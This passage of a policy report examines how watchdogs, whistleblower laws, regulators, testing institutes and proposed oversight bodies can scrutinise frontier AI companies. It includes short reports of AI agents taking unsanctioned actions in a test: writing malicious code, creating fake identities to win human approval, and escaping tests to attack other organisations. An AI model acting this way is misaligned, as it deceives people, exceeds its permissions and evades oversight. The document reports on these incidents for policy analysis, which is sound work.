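Korbak said OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that it fired him over how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said OpenAI accused her of opening an executive's email. She said the company had given her that access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked. Balesni believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests (ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026)).

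OpenAI denied that the firings were about safety concerns or speaking out. It said it had found a pattern of misconduct that clearly violated its rules on handling information, but gave no details, according to Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*. OpenAI also did not link the firings to METR. Later reports pointed to a different outside contact, Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research. OpenAI had reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found Signal chats with him that were set to delete automatically. The researchers say they never gave OpenAI's confidential information to anyone outside the company.

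OpenAI had serious reasons to worry about leaks. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* reports that OpenAI suspected the researchers of leaking model designs, and that the firings followed the arrest of an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging an executive meeting room. Outside evaluation also depends on confidentiality, because companies will show evaluators less if they think employees are passing on more than the companies agreed to share.

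Disappearing messages don't prove a leak, because many people use them for ordinary privacy, although they also destroy the record that could show whether one happened. OpenAI has not published evidence that would let an outsider decide who is right. Even if the company had good grounds, it hasn't explained them, so other employees have to guess which conversations could get them fired. The researchers wrote that colleagues had become "afraid to speak".

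They also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to end its work with METR or restrict what outside auditors could see. OpenAI did sign its agreement with METR in November, and no public evidence links the agreement's narrow scope to the dismissals.

Similar disputes have happened before. In April 2024 OpenAI fired two researchers, including Leopold Aschenbrenner, for alleged leaks (Woo and Palazzolo, *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*). Aschenbrenner later said he had shared a safety document with outside researchers after removing sensitive details, much as Balesni did, according to the 2026 letter. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive who had objected to a product launch and raised concerns about children. The company said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues point out that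 almost nobody could prove such a firing was retaliation, since the company holds most of the evidence.

### Testing without permission

Researchers can test public products without an insider's help, but they need an account. AI companies' terms of service usually forbid users from bypassing safeguards or producing harmful material, and a researcher looking for dangerous flaws may have to do both. In the winter of 2023–24, the artist Reid Southen tested whether Midjourney's image generator would reproduce scenes from films. Midjourney banned him, then banned him again when he opened new accounts.

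Watchdogs also face legal risk under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation and lets some victims sue. The Supreme Court narrowed the law in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), ruling that people who are allowed to use a system don't violate the Act merely by using it for a forbidden purpose. In 2022 the Justice Department said it would not prosecute good-faith security research, but that policy doesn't stop companies from suing. It is also about security flaws, so a researcher who gets a chatbot to give a teenager dangerous diet advice may not know whether it applies.

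Companies can also sue watchdogs for breaking their terms of service. In 2023 X, Musk's social media company, sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that had reported on hate speech on the platform. X said the group had collected data in breach of the platform's terms and cost the company tens of millions of dollars in advertising. A federal judge in California dismissed the suit in March 2024, finding that X wanted to punish the group for its speech. He relied partly on a state law against lawsuits meant to silence public debate. Some states have no such law, and even a defendant who wins may spend months in court.

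Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a remedy in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024). It has two parts:

- **A legal safe harbour:** the company promises not to sue over good-faith research that follows its rules for reporting flaws.
- **A technical safe harbour:** the company promises not to suspend researchers' accounts for such work. Universities or other trusted bodies could vet the researchers, so that the company doesn't choose only friendly ones, and suspended researchers could appeal.

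Criminals could call themselves researchers to get the protection the promise offers. Vetting would stop some of them, and the promise would not cover anyone who used a flaw to cause harm. But a company would still find it hard to tell a researcher from an attacker during a test, so it has a fair reason to ask researchers to register first.

Companies have adopted only parts of this proposal. Several already protected people who looked for conventional security flaws. After seeing an early draft, OpenAI extended its legal promise to research on model vulnerabilities and academic work on model safety. Longpre and colleagues thought the promise's scope was still unclear. Cohere, a Canadian developer, allowed adversarial testing but made no explicit legal promise. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs programmes that reward people for reporting security flaws, published standard wording that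 companies can use to protect good-faith AI research.

The EU's Code of Practice goes further by committing its signatories not to retaliate, legally or technically, against independent evaluators who test their models and publish the results. This protection applies only if the evaluators follow certain rules, such as not misusing personal data or deliberately disrupting the service. Anthropic, Google, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI signed this part of the code, but Meta refused. The promise concerns large-scale risks, and each company sets the criteria for who gets access. A child-safety group that tests a companion chatbot with an ordinary account may therefore get no protection.

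### Whistleblower protection

California, the US federal government and the EU protect different people and different disclosures.

| Law | Who is covered | Which disclosures count | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents | Reports of catastrophic danger or breaches of SB 53, to the attorney general, a federal authority, or certain people inside the company | Other staff, contractors, and smaller-scale harm |
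| US federal law | Depends on the statute | Mainly specific offences, such as securities fraud | Dangers that break no law |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Employees, contractors, job applicants and former staff | Breaches of listed EU laws, including the AI Act since August 2026 | Dangers that break no listed law |

SB 53 protects safety staff who report a catastrophic risk, which it defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A report that a chatbot is encouraging users to harm themselves would probably not qualify, because each case would be a separate incident. Another California law protects any employee who reports a suspected legal violation to the authorities, but the employee has to identify a law the company may have broken. SB 53 also requires the largest developers to give safety staff an anonymous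 way to report concerns internally.

No single federal law protects whistleblowers in private companies. Sayidali and colleagues conclude that it is unclear whether the law would have protected an employee who had foreseen the Hugging Face attack and warned a government body. New York's law is an exception among the states because it also covers some dangers to the public that are not illegal.

Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would fill much of this gap. It would protect AI employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if it breaks no law. The same standard has applied to federal employees for decades, so courts have experience with it. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, and included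 contractors. Congress had passed neither proposal by late August. Koch, one of the three writers who recommend the bill, runs a nonprofit that supports AI whistleblowers.

The EU's whistleblower directive protects the widest range of people, and in November 2025 the European Commission opened a channel for anonymous reports to its AI Office. But many of the leading companies' researchers work in California, where the directive is unlikely to protect them from being fired.

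American law offers the least help to employees who take their concerns to a watchdog. If an OpenAI researcher warned someone at Redwood Research about a dangerous model, SB 53 would not protect the researcher, however serious the danger. It is sensible to favour official recipients, because an attorney general can investigate a trade secret without revealing it, while a campaign group might publish it. But the EU directive protects people who go public if the authorities fail to act in time, or if there is an imminent danger to the public. SB 53 does not protect an employee who goes public after the attorney general fails to respond to a report.

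## What powers do regulators have that watchdogs lack?

A regulator can force an AI company to hand over records, answer questions, change its practices or pay a fine, and in the EU it can also take a model off the market. A watchdog can do none of this without the company's agreement. But a regulator has to give reasons and hear the company's side, so it usually acts more slowly. The laws written specifically for advanced models are very new, and no regulator has announced a fine under them.

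### Getting information

The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, demand documents and information from companies that make general-purpose models. The Commission's AI Office does most of this work. Each request must give its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and warn of the fines for a false or incomplete answer, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 91*. The company remains responsible for the answer even if its lawyers write it. By contrast, companies can ignore a watchdog's questionnaire, as four did with the Future of Life Institute's in 2026.

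Some regulators can demand information without accusing a company of anything. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer-protection agency, ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and xAI, to explain how they measure and limit the harm that companion chatbots do to children. A child-safety group would have to wait for a lawsuit or a leak to learn this.

The Commission can also test a model itself or appoint independent experts to test it, and *Article 92* includes source code in the access it can request. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the detailed procedure. Access can extend to the model's weights, the computers that host it, and everything the company's own employees can see. The company must not impose technical limits that hinder a proper evaluation. The Commission can order it to switch off logs that would show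 what the inspectors looked at, so the company can't work out from their queries what they suspect. No embedded evaluator is known to have terms this strong. Transluce, for example, has to ask OpenAI for any extra access.

A July 2026 amendment to the AI Act, the Digital Omnibus, added on-site inspections to the AI Office's powers, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. This power appears to apply to the Office's supervision of AI systems, meaning products built on models. The procedural rules for evaluating models don't mention searching premises. The difference may not matter much for ChatGPT, because the Office supervises products that a company builds on its own model. But it could lead to a dispute if inspectors wanted to visit OpenAI to examine a model that it used only internally.

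Regulators can also question staff. The Commission can interview company employees during an investigation, according to *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026). California's attorney general can require people to testify under a state law that applies to many kinds of business, and can ask a judge to enforce the demand. Engineers may lose their jobs for volunteering information to a watchdog, but a subpoena gives them a legal duty to answer.

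Even a legal demand may not get investigators what they want, and California says its subpoenas to OpenAI did not. But the state could take the matter to a judge, whereas METR had to accept Anthropic's redactions.

### Changing what a company does

Watchdogs can propose standards, as the AI Evaluator Forum did with AEF-1, but companies can ignore those standards. Legislatures write the main legal duties and often leave the details to a regulator. New York's Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers, will be able to write rules under the state's RAISE Act. California's attorney general can enforce SB 53 but can't add requirements to it.

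The AI Office can set standards indirectly, because it judges whether companies have evaluated their models properly. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, which the office published in October 2026, describes its plan to score outside evaluators for qualifications and independence. In January 2027 the office will hold a workshop on embedded evaluators. The Commission's *Call for participants* lists questions for the workshop, including what access evaluators should have and when a company may redact or delay their reports. The answers won't be binding, but if the AI Office gave less credit to evaluations done under restrictive terms, companies would have a reason to offer evaluators better terms.

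The Commission can also turn a company's promise into a legal duty. Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, a company in talks with the AI Office can offer to reduce a systemic risk (a risk of large-scale harm). The Commission can then make the offer binding and end the matter. If companies had made their 2023 White House commitments this way, breaking one could have led to a fine.

Under *Article 101*, the European Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, if it finds that the company broke the rules intentionally or negligently. The 3% limit applies to companies with turnover above €500 million. The Commission can also fine a company for withholding a document, giving a misleading answer or refusing access to a model, even if the model turns out to be safe.

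The strongest power is to stop a release or withdraw a model. Article 93 lets the Commission "request" that a company restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and ignoring such a request is itself grounds for a fine. After the Hugging Face attack, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

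Even before opening formal proceedings, the Commission can order a company to keep a model off the market if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. It needs only a provisional finding that the company broke the law.

Regulators can sometimes stop a product without a special AI law. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. OpenAI took ChatGPT offline in Italy and restored it about four weeks later, after adding clearer privacy information, a way for people to object and an age check. Few of the campaigns described earlier achieved as much so quickly.

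### The EU, California and New York

The main laws on advanced models differ most in their penalties and in whether they let anyone stop a release.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Duties from 2 August 2025, enforcement from 2 August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Who has the main duties | Makers of general-purpose models, with extra duties for those that pose systemic risks | Frontier AI companies with annual revenue above $500 million | Frontier AI companies with annual revenue above $500 million |
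| Main duties | Document models; assess and reduce systemic risks | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | Without undue delay | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Who enforces it | The Commission, through the AI Office | The attorney general | The attorney general, alongside a new state office |
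| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Power to stop a release | Yes | No | No |

New York's legislature first passed a stronger bill, which would have banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final law dropped that ban and follows California's law more closely.

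SB 53 lets companies redact trade secrets and security details from the documents they publish, but they must describe and justify the redactions as far as they safely can and keep the unredacted text for five years. METR voluntarily made a similar disclosure when it listed the evidence missing from its assessment of Anthropic.

The law doesn't fully cover some of the most serious recent failures. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that companies generally have to report a loss of control only when it leads to injury or damage. In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to require companies to monitor models during training and testing too, and to protect them better against attack. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, said this might make models safer but could also protect OpenAI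 from smaller competitors that can't afford the same measures. OpenAI made a similar argument about costs in 2025, when it asked for fewer state rules.

### What a regulator owes the company

Before the Commission fines a company, it must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The reply can be up to 50 pages long, plus evidence. The company can see the documents the findings rely on, with other people's secrets removed. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can usually read the full, unredacted file if they keep it confidential. If the Commission finds no grounds for action, it must close the case with a formal decision.

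The company can then challenge the fine in the EU's Court of Justice, which can cancel, reduce or increase it. The Commission normally has five years from the end of a breach to impose a fine. Each new step in the investigation restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years plus any time the case spends in court. In California the attorney general has to prove a violation to a judge, and the company can challenge the evidence and appeal.

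The Midas Project had none of these obligations when it accused OpenAI of breaking its promises over GPT-5.3-Codex. It had to avoid defaming the company, but otherwise it could publish as soon as it had read the documents. A regulator would have taken much longer, but it would also have checked OpenAI's reading of its framework against the company's internal records.

The same duties restrict whom the Commission can hire to help. Before it appoints an outside expert, it has to consider any staff, owners or resources that the expert shares with an AI company. It also has to consider any contracts the expert has had, over at least the previous 12 months, with the company under evaluation or its competitors. This rule covers two of the gaps that Bak-Coleman found in AEF-1, recent business ties and ties to competitors. It doesn't automatically exclude anyone, but the Commission would have to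 weigh METR's agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI before appointing METR. Companies can object to an expert they think is biased, but the Commission decides.

### Testing by consent

Government testing institutes have official status but few of these powers. The UK AI Security Institute gets access to advanced models through voluntary agreements with the major companies, according to a Reuters report published by Euronext. No British law requires a company to let the institute test a model before release.

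The institute can still learn a great deal. In one exercise, it put AI agents through a fictional cybersecurity scenario 122 times and found 19 unsanctioned actions across ten of the runs. Anthropic's agent took 17 and OpenAI's took two. Some of the activity targeted real people and organisations, and in one case an agent wrote malicious code and created fake identities to get a human to approve it. The institute published its findings, which embarrassed both companies. But it could not order either company to fix its agent, and it needs their agreement to test their next agents.

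The American equivalent, the Commerce Department's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), also relies largely on companies' cooperation. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

The White House has a separate, voluntary framework for reviewing certain powerful models before the public can use them. President Trump ordered it in June 2026, and his administration finished it on 1 August. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that officials showed it to selected technology companies and generally left out smaller and open-source developers. More than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish it, and Protect Democracy sued for the text but has obtained very little of it.

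Without the text, outsiders can't tell which models the government reviews, what counts as a bad result, or what officials do about one. Some of the text could reasonably stay secret, since a company that knew the exact tests could train its model to pass them, and attackers could look for whatever the tests miss. But those risks don't explain why the government can't publish which models the framework covers or what happens after a failed test. Companies that have seen the text also have an advantage over competitors that have to guess what it says.

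### One release, five responses

Suppose a company called Larkspur has annual revenue of $4 billion and sells its models in California and the EU. Its safety framework promises that any model the company rates as highly capable at hacking will launch with a monitor that detects and blocks users who attempt real attacks. Larkspur releases such a model with a safety report that gives the rating but doesn't mention the monitor. The monitor isn't finished, and an executive has written in an internal message that the launch can't wait for it.

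Larkspur also has an embedded evaluator and a voluntary testing agreement with the British institute.

| Who | What they could find out | What they could do |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign group | The safety report doesn't mention the monitor | Publish this; complain to officials |
| Embedded evaluator | The monitor isn't running; possibly why, if the agreement covers launch decisions | Warn managers or the board; publish what the agreement allows |
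| UK AI Security Institute | The model helps with attacks and nothing blocks them, if Larkspur gives access | Warn Larkspur and ministers; publish |
| California's attorney general | The executive's message, through a subpoena; what staff knew, through testimony | Sue for up to $1 million per violation; seek a court order under other state laws |
| EU AI Office | The message, through a request for documents; whether the model is dangerous, through its own tests | Request a fix or a recall; fine Larkspur up to $120 million |

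The embedded evaluator has the best chance of preventing the release because it could learn about the unfinished monitor weeks before anyone outside Larkspur. But Larkspur could ignore the warning. It could also redact the finding as an unrepaired security flaw, and could reasonably defend the redaction until the monitor was ready.

After the launch, the campaign group could act first, perhaps within a day, but it would have the weakest evidence, because a missing paragraph in a report doesn't prove that the monitor doesn't exist. The group could test the model by asking for help with an attack, but Larkspur might close the group's account.

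California's attorney general would have the simplest legal case. Under SB 53, the state would need to show only what Larkspur's framework promised and what Larkspur did. If Larkspur also told the public that it had followed the framework, the attorney general could add a claim for making a misleading statement. But a $1 million fine is about two hours of Larkspur's revenue, so Larkspur might decide that a quick launch was worth it. The attorney general could try to get more under other California laws, as he has done over the Hugging Face attack.

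The AI Office could impose a fine up to 120 times larger, but it would have more to prove. Because a broken promise isn't automatically a breach of the AI Act, the Commission would have to show that Larkspur had failed to properly assess or reduce a systemic risk. Larkspur might reply that its other safeguards were good enough. The Commission does have to take a company's commitments under the EU's Code of Practice into account when it sets a fine.

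The two authorities might not look at the case unless someone told them about it. California's attorney general can ignore a complaint, and the campaign group would have a weak position in Brussels too. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes a complaint tool that anyone can use to report the makers of AI systems under the AI Office's supervision. Businesses that build products on the underlying models have a separate channel for complaints about those models, and only they have the right to comment before the Commission closes a case they started.

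The group could probably complain about Larkspur's chatbot instead, or send the AI Office its evidence. But it could not go to court if the Office failed to respond, whereas noyb can if a data protection authority fails to respond.

### Where public bodies fall short

Regulators can demand far more information than they have the staff to read. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the AI Office's enforcement unit had 36 people a few days before the Office received its enforcement powers. McNeil reported that the Office was adding 38 people, though it's unclear how far the two figures overlap. The whole Office employs more than 125 people, but they include lawyers and administrators, and part of the Office's job is to promote AI in Europe. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the nonprofit Pour Demain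 that recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models.

The AI Office can get help from a panel of 60 independent scientists and from the experts it appoints. Although it has more legal power than a watchdog, it also faces the shortage of specialists, because it will often need people who work for METR, Apollo Research or the companies themselves.

National authorities are further behind. They enforce the Act for many AI products, including those that companies build on someone else's model. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reported that by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which office would be their contact point. Someone with a complaint about a small European company's chatbot might therefore have nowhere useful to send it.

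Enforcement has been slow, although the EU's powers are only four months old. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after those powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Companies whose models pose systemic risks received extra questions. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told Euractiv that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright.

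In October the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the summer's incidents, in which their AI agents escaped from tests and attacked other organisations. Bloomberg reported in early December that formal proceedings could open that month or in January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

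California moved faster, suing OpenAI about four months after the Hugging Face attack, though apparently not under SB 53. So far, the most forceful public response to a frontier AI incident has come from a prosecutor using general powers, while AI-specific laws have led mainly to questions and paperwork. That may change as the AI Office gains experience.

The AI Act may also not cover the activity that caused the attacks, because it exempts research and both companies' agents escaped during testing. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks properly, but legal experts had questioned that interpretation in October. If the experts are right, the AI Office will have its strongest powers over models on sale and much weaker ones over unreleased models, which watchdogs also find hardest to study.

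A regulator may also learn a lot and publish very little. The Commission and the outside experts who work for it must protect the business secrets they obtain. In California, companies' incident reports are exempt from public-records requests, and the state will publish only an anonymised summary each year, starting in 2027. The public therefore might learn more about a company from METR's redacted assessment than from an official investigation with full access. CAISSI has stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

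Public bodies can also face political pressure. The AI Office is part of the Commission and doesn't have to meet the same independence requirements as the national authorities that supervise AI products, according to a presentation published by the Council of the EU. The Commission also negotiates trade with the United States, whose president has objected to its fines on American technology companies. That gives the Commission a reason to hesitate before fining OpenAI, whatever the AI Office's specialists conclude.

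CAISSI is more exposed. In April 2026 the administration hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of the centre's parent agency has run it since. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cited a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. According to the same report, the commerce secretary had invited both men about six months earlier to help run the centre.

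In November two former government officials told the Associated Press that CAISI staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. They spoke anonymously to protect people who still work there. Critics fear that the White House could soften or bury findings that would hurt the technology industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre the extra influence and money it needs.

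None of these reports shows that anyone in the White House has changed a test result. But as long as CAISI publishes nothing, outsiders could not tell if someone did.

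## What could a dedicated AI oversight body look like?

An AI oversight body would be a permanent institution whose main task is to supervise AI developers. Most proposals model it on an existing body in another industry, such as nuclear power, accounting or aviation. Under some proposals, developers would need the body's approval for every release of a powerful model, while under others it would only investigate accidents. Several bills in the US Congress would create such a body, but none has passed. Since a Supreme Court ruling in June 2026, Congress probably can't stop a president from firing the head of a federal AI regulator.

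The designs differ mainly in who appoints the body, who pays for it, what it can demand, what it can stop, and who checks it. The table compares the institutions the proposals copy, along with SB 813, a California bill.

| Design and example | Who appoints it | Who pays | What it can demand | What it can stop | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing agency: Nuclear Regulatory Commission | The president and Senate | Mostly the licensed companies | Proof that a plant is safe | Building or running a plant | Courts and Congress |
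| Resident inspectors: nuclear plants | The regulator | Mostly the licensed companies | Access equal to an employee's | Nothing directly; the regulator can close the plant | The regulator |
| Overseer of auditors: Public Company Accounting Oversight Board | The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | Listed companies and brokers | Auditors' files and testimony | An auditor's work for listed companies | The SEC and courts |
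| Licensed private verifiers: SB 813 | The state licenses them | Companies that want certification | What a company must show to be certified | Certification | The state |
| Accident investigator: National Transportation Safety Board | The president and Senate | Taxpayers | Evidence about an accident | Nothing | Congress |
| Industry-run body: Financial Industry Regulatory Authority | Its members and its own board | Its members | Members' records and testimony | A member's right to trade | The SEC and courts |

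### A licensing agency

Under a licensing system, a company has to show that its product is safe enough before selling it. The Midas Project could complain about GPT-5.3-Codex only after OpenAI had released it. A licensing agency could have withheld approval until OpenAI produced its internal evidence.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create such a system for advanced AI models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) argues that the act would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does, although the White House describes its reviews as voluntary.

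An agency would still need a standard for deciding which models are safe enough, and evaluators haven't agreed on one. A licence to release a model also wouldn't cover the months when a company uses it internally. The attack on Hugging Face began during a test, so a law that regulated only releases would not have applied to it.

Nuclear licensing gives outsiders useful rights. People with a direct interest in a reactor can ask for a hearing, and anyone can petition the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to change, suspend or revoke a licence. The Commission's staff must either start that process or explain in writing why they won't. The Midas Project has no right to such an answer from California's attorney general. But courts seldom overturn the Commission's refusals, so petitioners are more likely to receive an explanation than to get a reactor shut down.

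### Resident inspectors

Resident inspectors would do much the same work as embedded evaluators, but with a legal right of access. American nuclear rules have long required plants to give inspectors office space and the same access as regular employees. They also forbid plants from warning staff that an inspector is coming. Anthropic has promised METR employee-like access, but only voluntarily.

Inspectors may grow too close to the people they work beside, so the Nuclear Regulatory Commission limits how long they stay at one plant. A greater danger is that their agency does too little about the problems they find. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten a football-sized hole in the reactor's lid. Resident inspectors had been at the plant for years. The Commission's inspector general found that officials had let the plant's owner delay an inspection,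 largely to spare the company the cost of an early shutdown.

Banking has had similar failures. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors. The Federal Reserve's own review concluded that supervisors had not pushed the bank hard enough to fix its problems.

Inspectors need protection from politicians as well as companies. David Duvenaud, who once led a team evaluating alignment at Anthropic, said evaluators must have deep access and protection from retaliation, and must "not be politically captured" (Vennavally-Rao, 2026, *Canadian experts back call for independent watchdogs*).

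How much a watchdog would learn from an oversight body depends on which industry's disclosure rules the law copied. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission publishes most of its inspection reports, so a local campaign group can read what inspectors found and petition about it. Bank examiners' findings are confidential by law. If AI inspectors followed the banking model, they could know far more than METR does now but tell the public less than METR does.

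### A public overseer of private auditors

After the energy company Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in 2002. Public companies still hire and pay their own auditors, but the Board sets standards for their audits, inspects a sample, and can fine auditors or bar them from doing these audits.

Brundage and colleagues want a similar nonprofit for AI, an "auditor of auditors." It could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and its standards would need government approval. They also want waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors, and standard contracts to stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor.

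A public board would address many doubts about evaluators' independence, because the board, rather than the evaluators, would write and enforce the rules on conflicts of interest. It could close the loopholes that Bak-Coleman found in AEF-1 whether or not evaluators agreed. But it would have no direct power over an AI company that ignored a critical audit.

The accounting board's record is mixed. In 2023, two decades after the board began, its inspectors found that auditors had not gathered enough evidence to support their opinion in about 46% of the audits they reviewed. The inspectors often pick risky audits, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. An oversight body can also leak confidential information. In 2019 the accounting firm KPMG paid a $50 million penalty, partly for using stolen lists of the audits that the board planned to inspect, which it had obtained through staff it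 hired from the board.

Watchdogs could send the overseer tips about bad audits, as anyone can in accounting. The accounting board has also taken advice from a group of investors' representatives. An AI overseer could set up a similar group with members from child-safety or privacy organizations, though they couldn't force it to act.

### Private verifiers licensed by the state

Governments could also license private organisations to decide whether AI companies are managing their risks well enough. Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed this in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019). The government would set the goals, and private regulators would compete to find good ways to meet them. These regulators could change their tests faster than a legislature could change a law.

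California state senator Jerry McNerney took up the idea in SB 813, which he introduced in 2025. In an early version, the attorney general would license the private bodies, and a developer could choose to seek certification from one. A certified developer would gain a defence in lawsuits over injuries caused by its AI.

That would encourage companies to let verifiers in, but it would make lawsuits harder to win, and lawsuits are one of the few ways outsiders can force a company to release internal records. A verifier might also attract more business by being lenient. The state could revoke its licence, but officials would first have to notice the leniency.

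### How the FRONTIER Act would work

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as introduced in July, would require the largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the previous three years, to undergo private verification. Smaller frontier developers above a lower threshold would need only a yearly outside audit of whether they followed their own safety frameworks.

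Each of the largest developers would have to hire a verifier licensed by a new under secretary for AI security in the Commerce Department. The verifier would get unredacted records and access to staff and systems, and would assess the company's internal use of models as well as its products. At least every six months, it would send a report to the company and the government at the same time, so the company could not keep unfavorable findings from the government.

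Suppose Larkspur, the imaginary company that released a hacking-capable model without its promised monitor, had passed an assessment in the spring. In the summer its verifier discovers that the monitor isn't running and decides that its earlier conclusion no longer holds. The bill sets out what would happen next:

1. The verifier has seven days to report the change to Larkspur and the government.
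2. Larkspur has seven days to tell the verifier how it will respond.
3. The verifier has another seven days to judge whether that response is good enough.
4. Larkspur must send the government its response and the verifier's opinion within 21 days of receiving the report.

The bill doesn't require Larkspur to take the verifier's advice, although the under secretary could write rules that do. If the verifier saw an imminent risk of catastrophe, it would have to tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours. The secretary could then order Larkspur to stop developing, releasing or using the model. An emergency order could last up to 45 days before the secretary had to issue a final order, which could last 90 days and be renewed. Larkspur could ask the secretary for a hearing, but it generally couldn't go to court until the order was final. Breaking an order could cost Larkspur $10 million a day.

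The bill also sets out a process for disputes over redactions. Larkspur would have to publish a redacted version of each regular assessment and justify what it removed. If the under secretary, the US attorney general or a participating state attorney general thought a redaction was excessive, the under secretary would review it within 30 days. A watchdog could not ask for that review, nor could it get the full report through a freedom-of-information request.

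The main weakness is that Larkspur would still choose its verifier. Regulations would have to cover conflicts of interest, and a verifier could lose its licence for approving a model that turned out to be unsafe, which gives it a reason to be strict. But the experiment in Gujarat suggests that it would be safer for someone else to assign and pay the verifiers. Verifiers would also be immune from most lawsuits over catastrophes, so people harmed by a careless assessment could rarely sue.

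Under the FRONTIER Act, members of the public could confidentially report serious incidents to the under secretary. The Act says that the under secretary "shall" review developers' reports and "may" review reports from the public. A watchdog could therefore submit a warning officially, but the under secretary would not have to review it.

### An accident investigator

The National Transportation Safety Board investigates every civil aviation accident in the United States and major accidents in other kinds of transport. It can demand documents and question witnesses, but it can't punish anyone. It publishes its findings and recommends changes. People may speak more freely to investigators who can't fine them, and the law bars the use of the Board's reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages.

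A permanent AI oversight board would have been useful after the attack on Hugging Face. Goyal and colleagues point out that the only outside investigation at the time relied on three researchers, whose report OpenAI could redact. A permanent board could have chosen its own questions, stayed for months, and published without OpenAI's permission. Other companies could then have looked for the same weaknesses in their own systems.

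But such a board mainly acts after something has gone wrong. It would also need a broad definition of "accident". If the law covered only escapes and cyberattacks, the board might never examine a series of suicides after conversations with chatbots.

When the National Transportation Safety Board sends a recommendation to the transportation secretary, the secretary must answer in writing within 90 days and explain any refusal. A law could require AI companies to answer an oversight body's recommendations in the same way, but in public. The Board also briefs the families of people killed in major air crashes and publishes much of its evidence. Families who believe a chatbot contributed to a death have no comparable way to learn what happened, short of a lawsuit.

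### An industry-run body

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers. Firms that deal with the public generally have to join. FINRA can fine or expel them, but the SEC, a government agency, must approve most of its rules and can overturn its penalties. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that FINRA probably could not expel one firm before the SEC had a chance to review the case.

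This design could bring in money and technical staff quickly, because the companies already have both. Unlike the White House Accord, it would also bind companies that preferred not to take part, if the law made membership compulsory.

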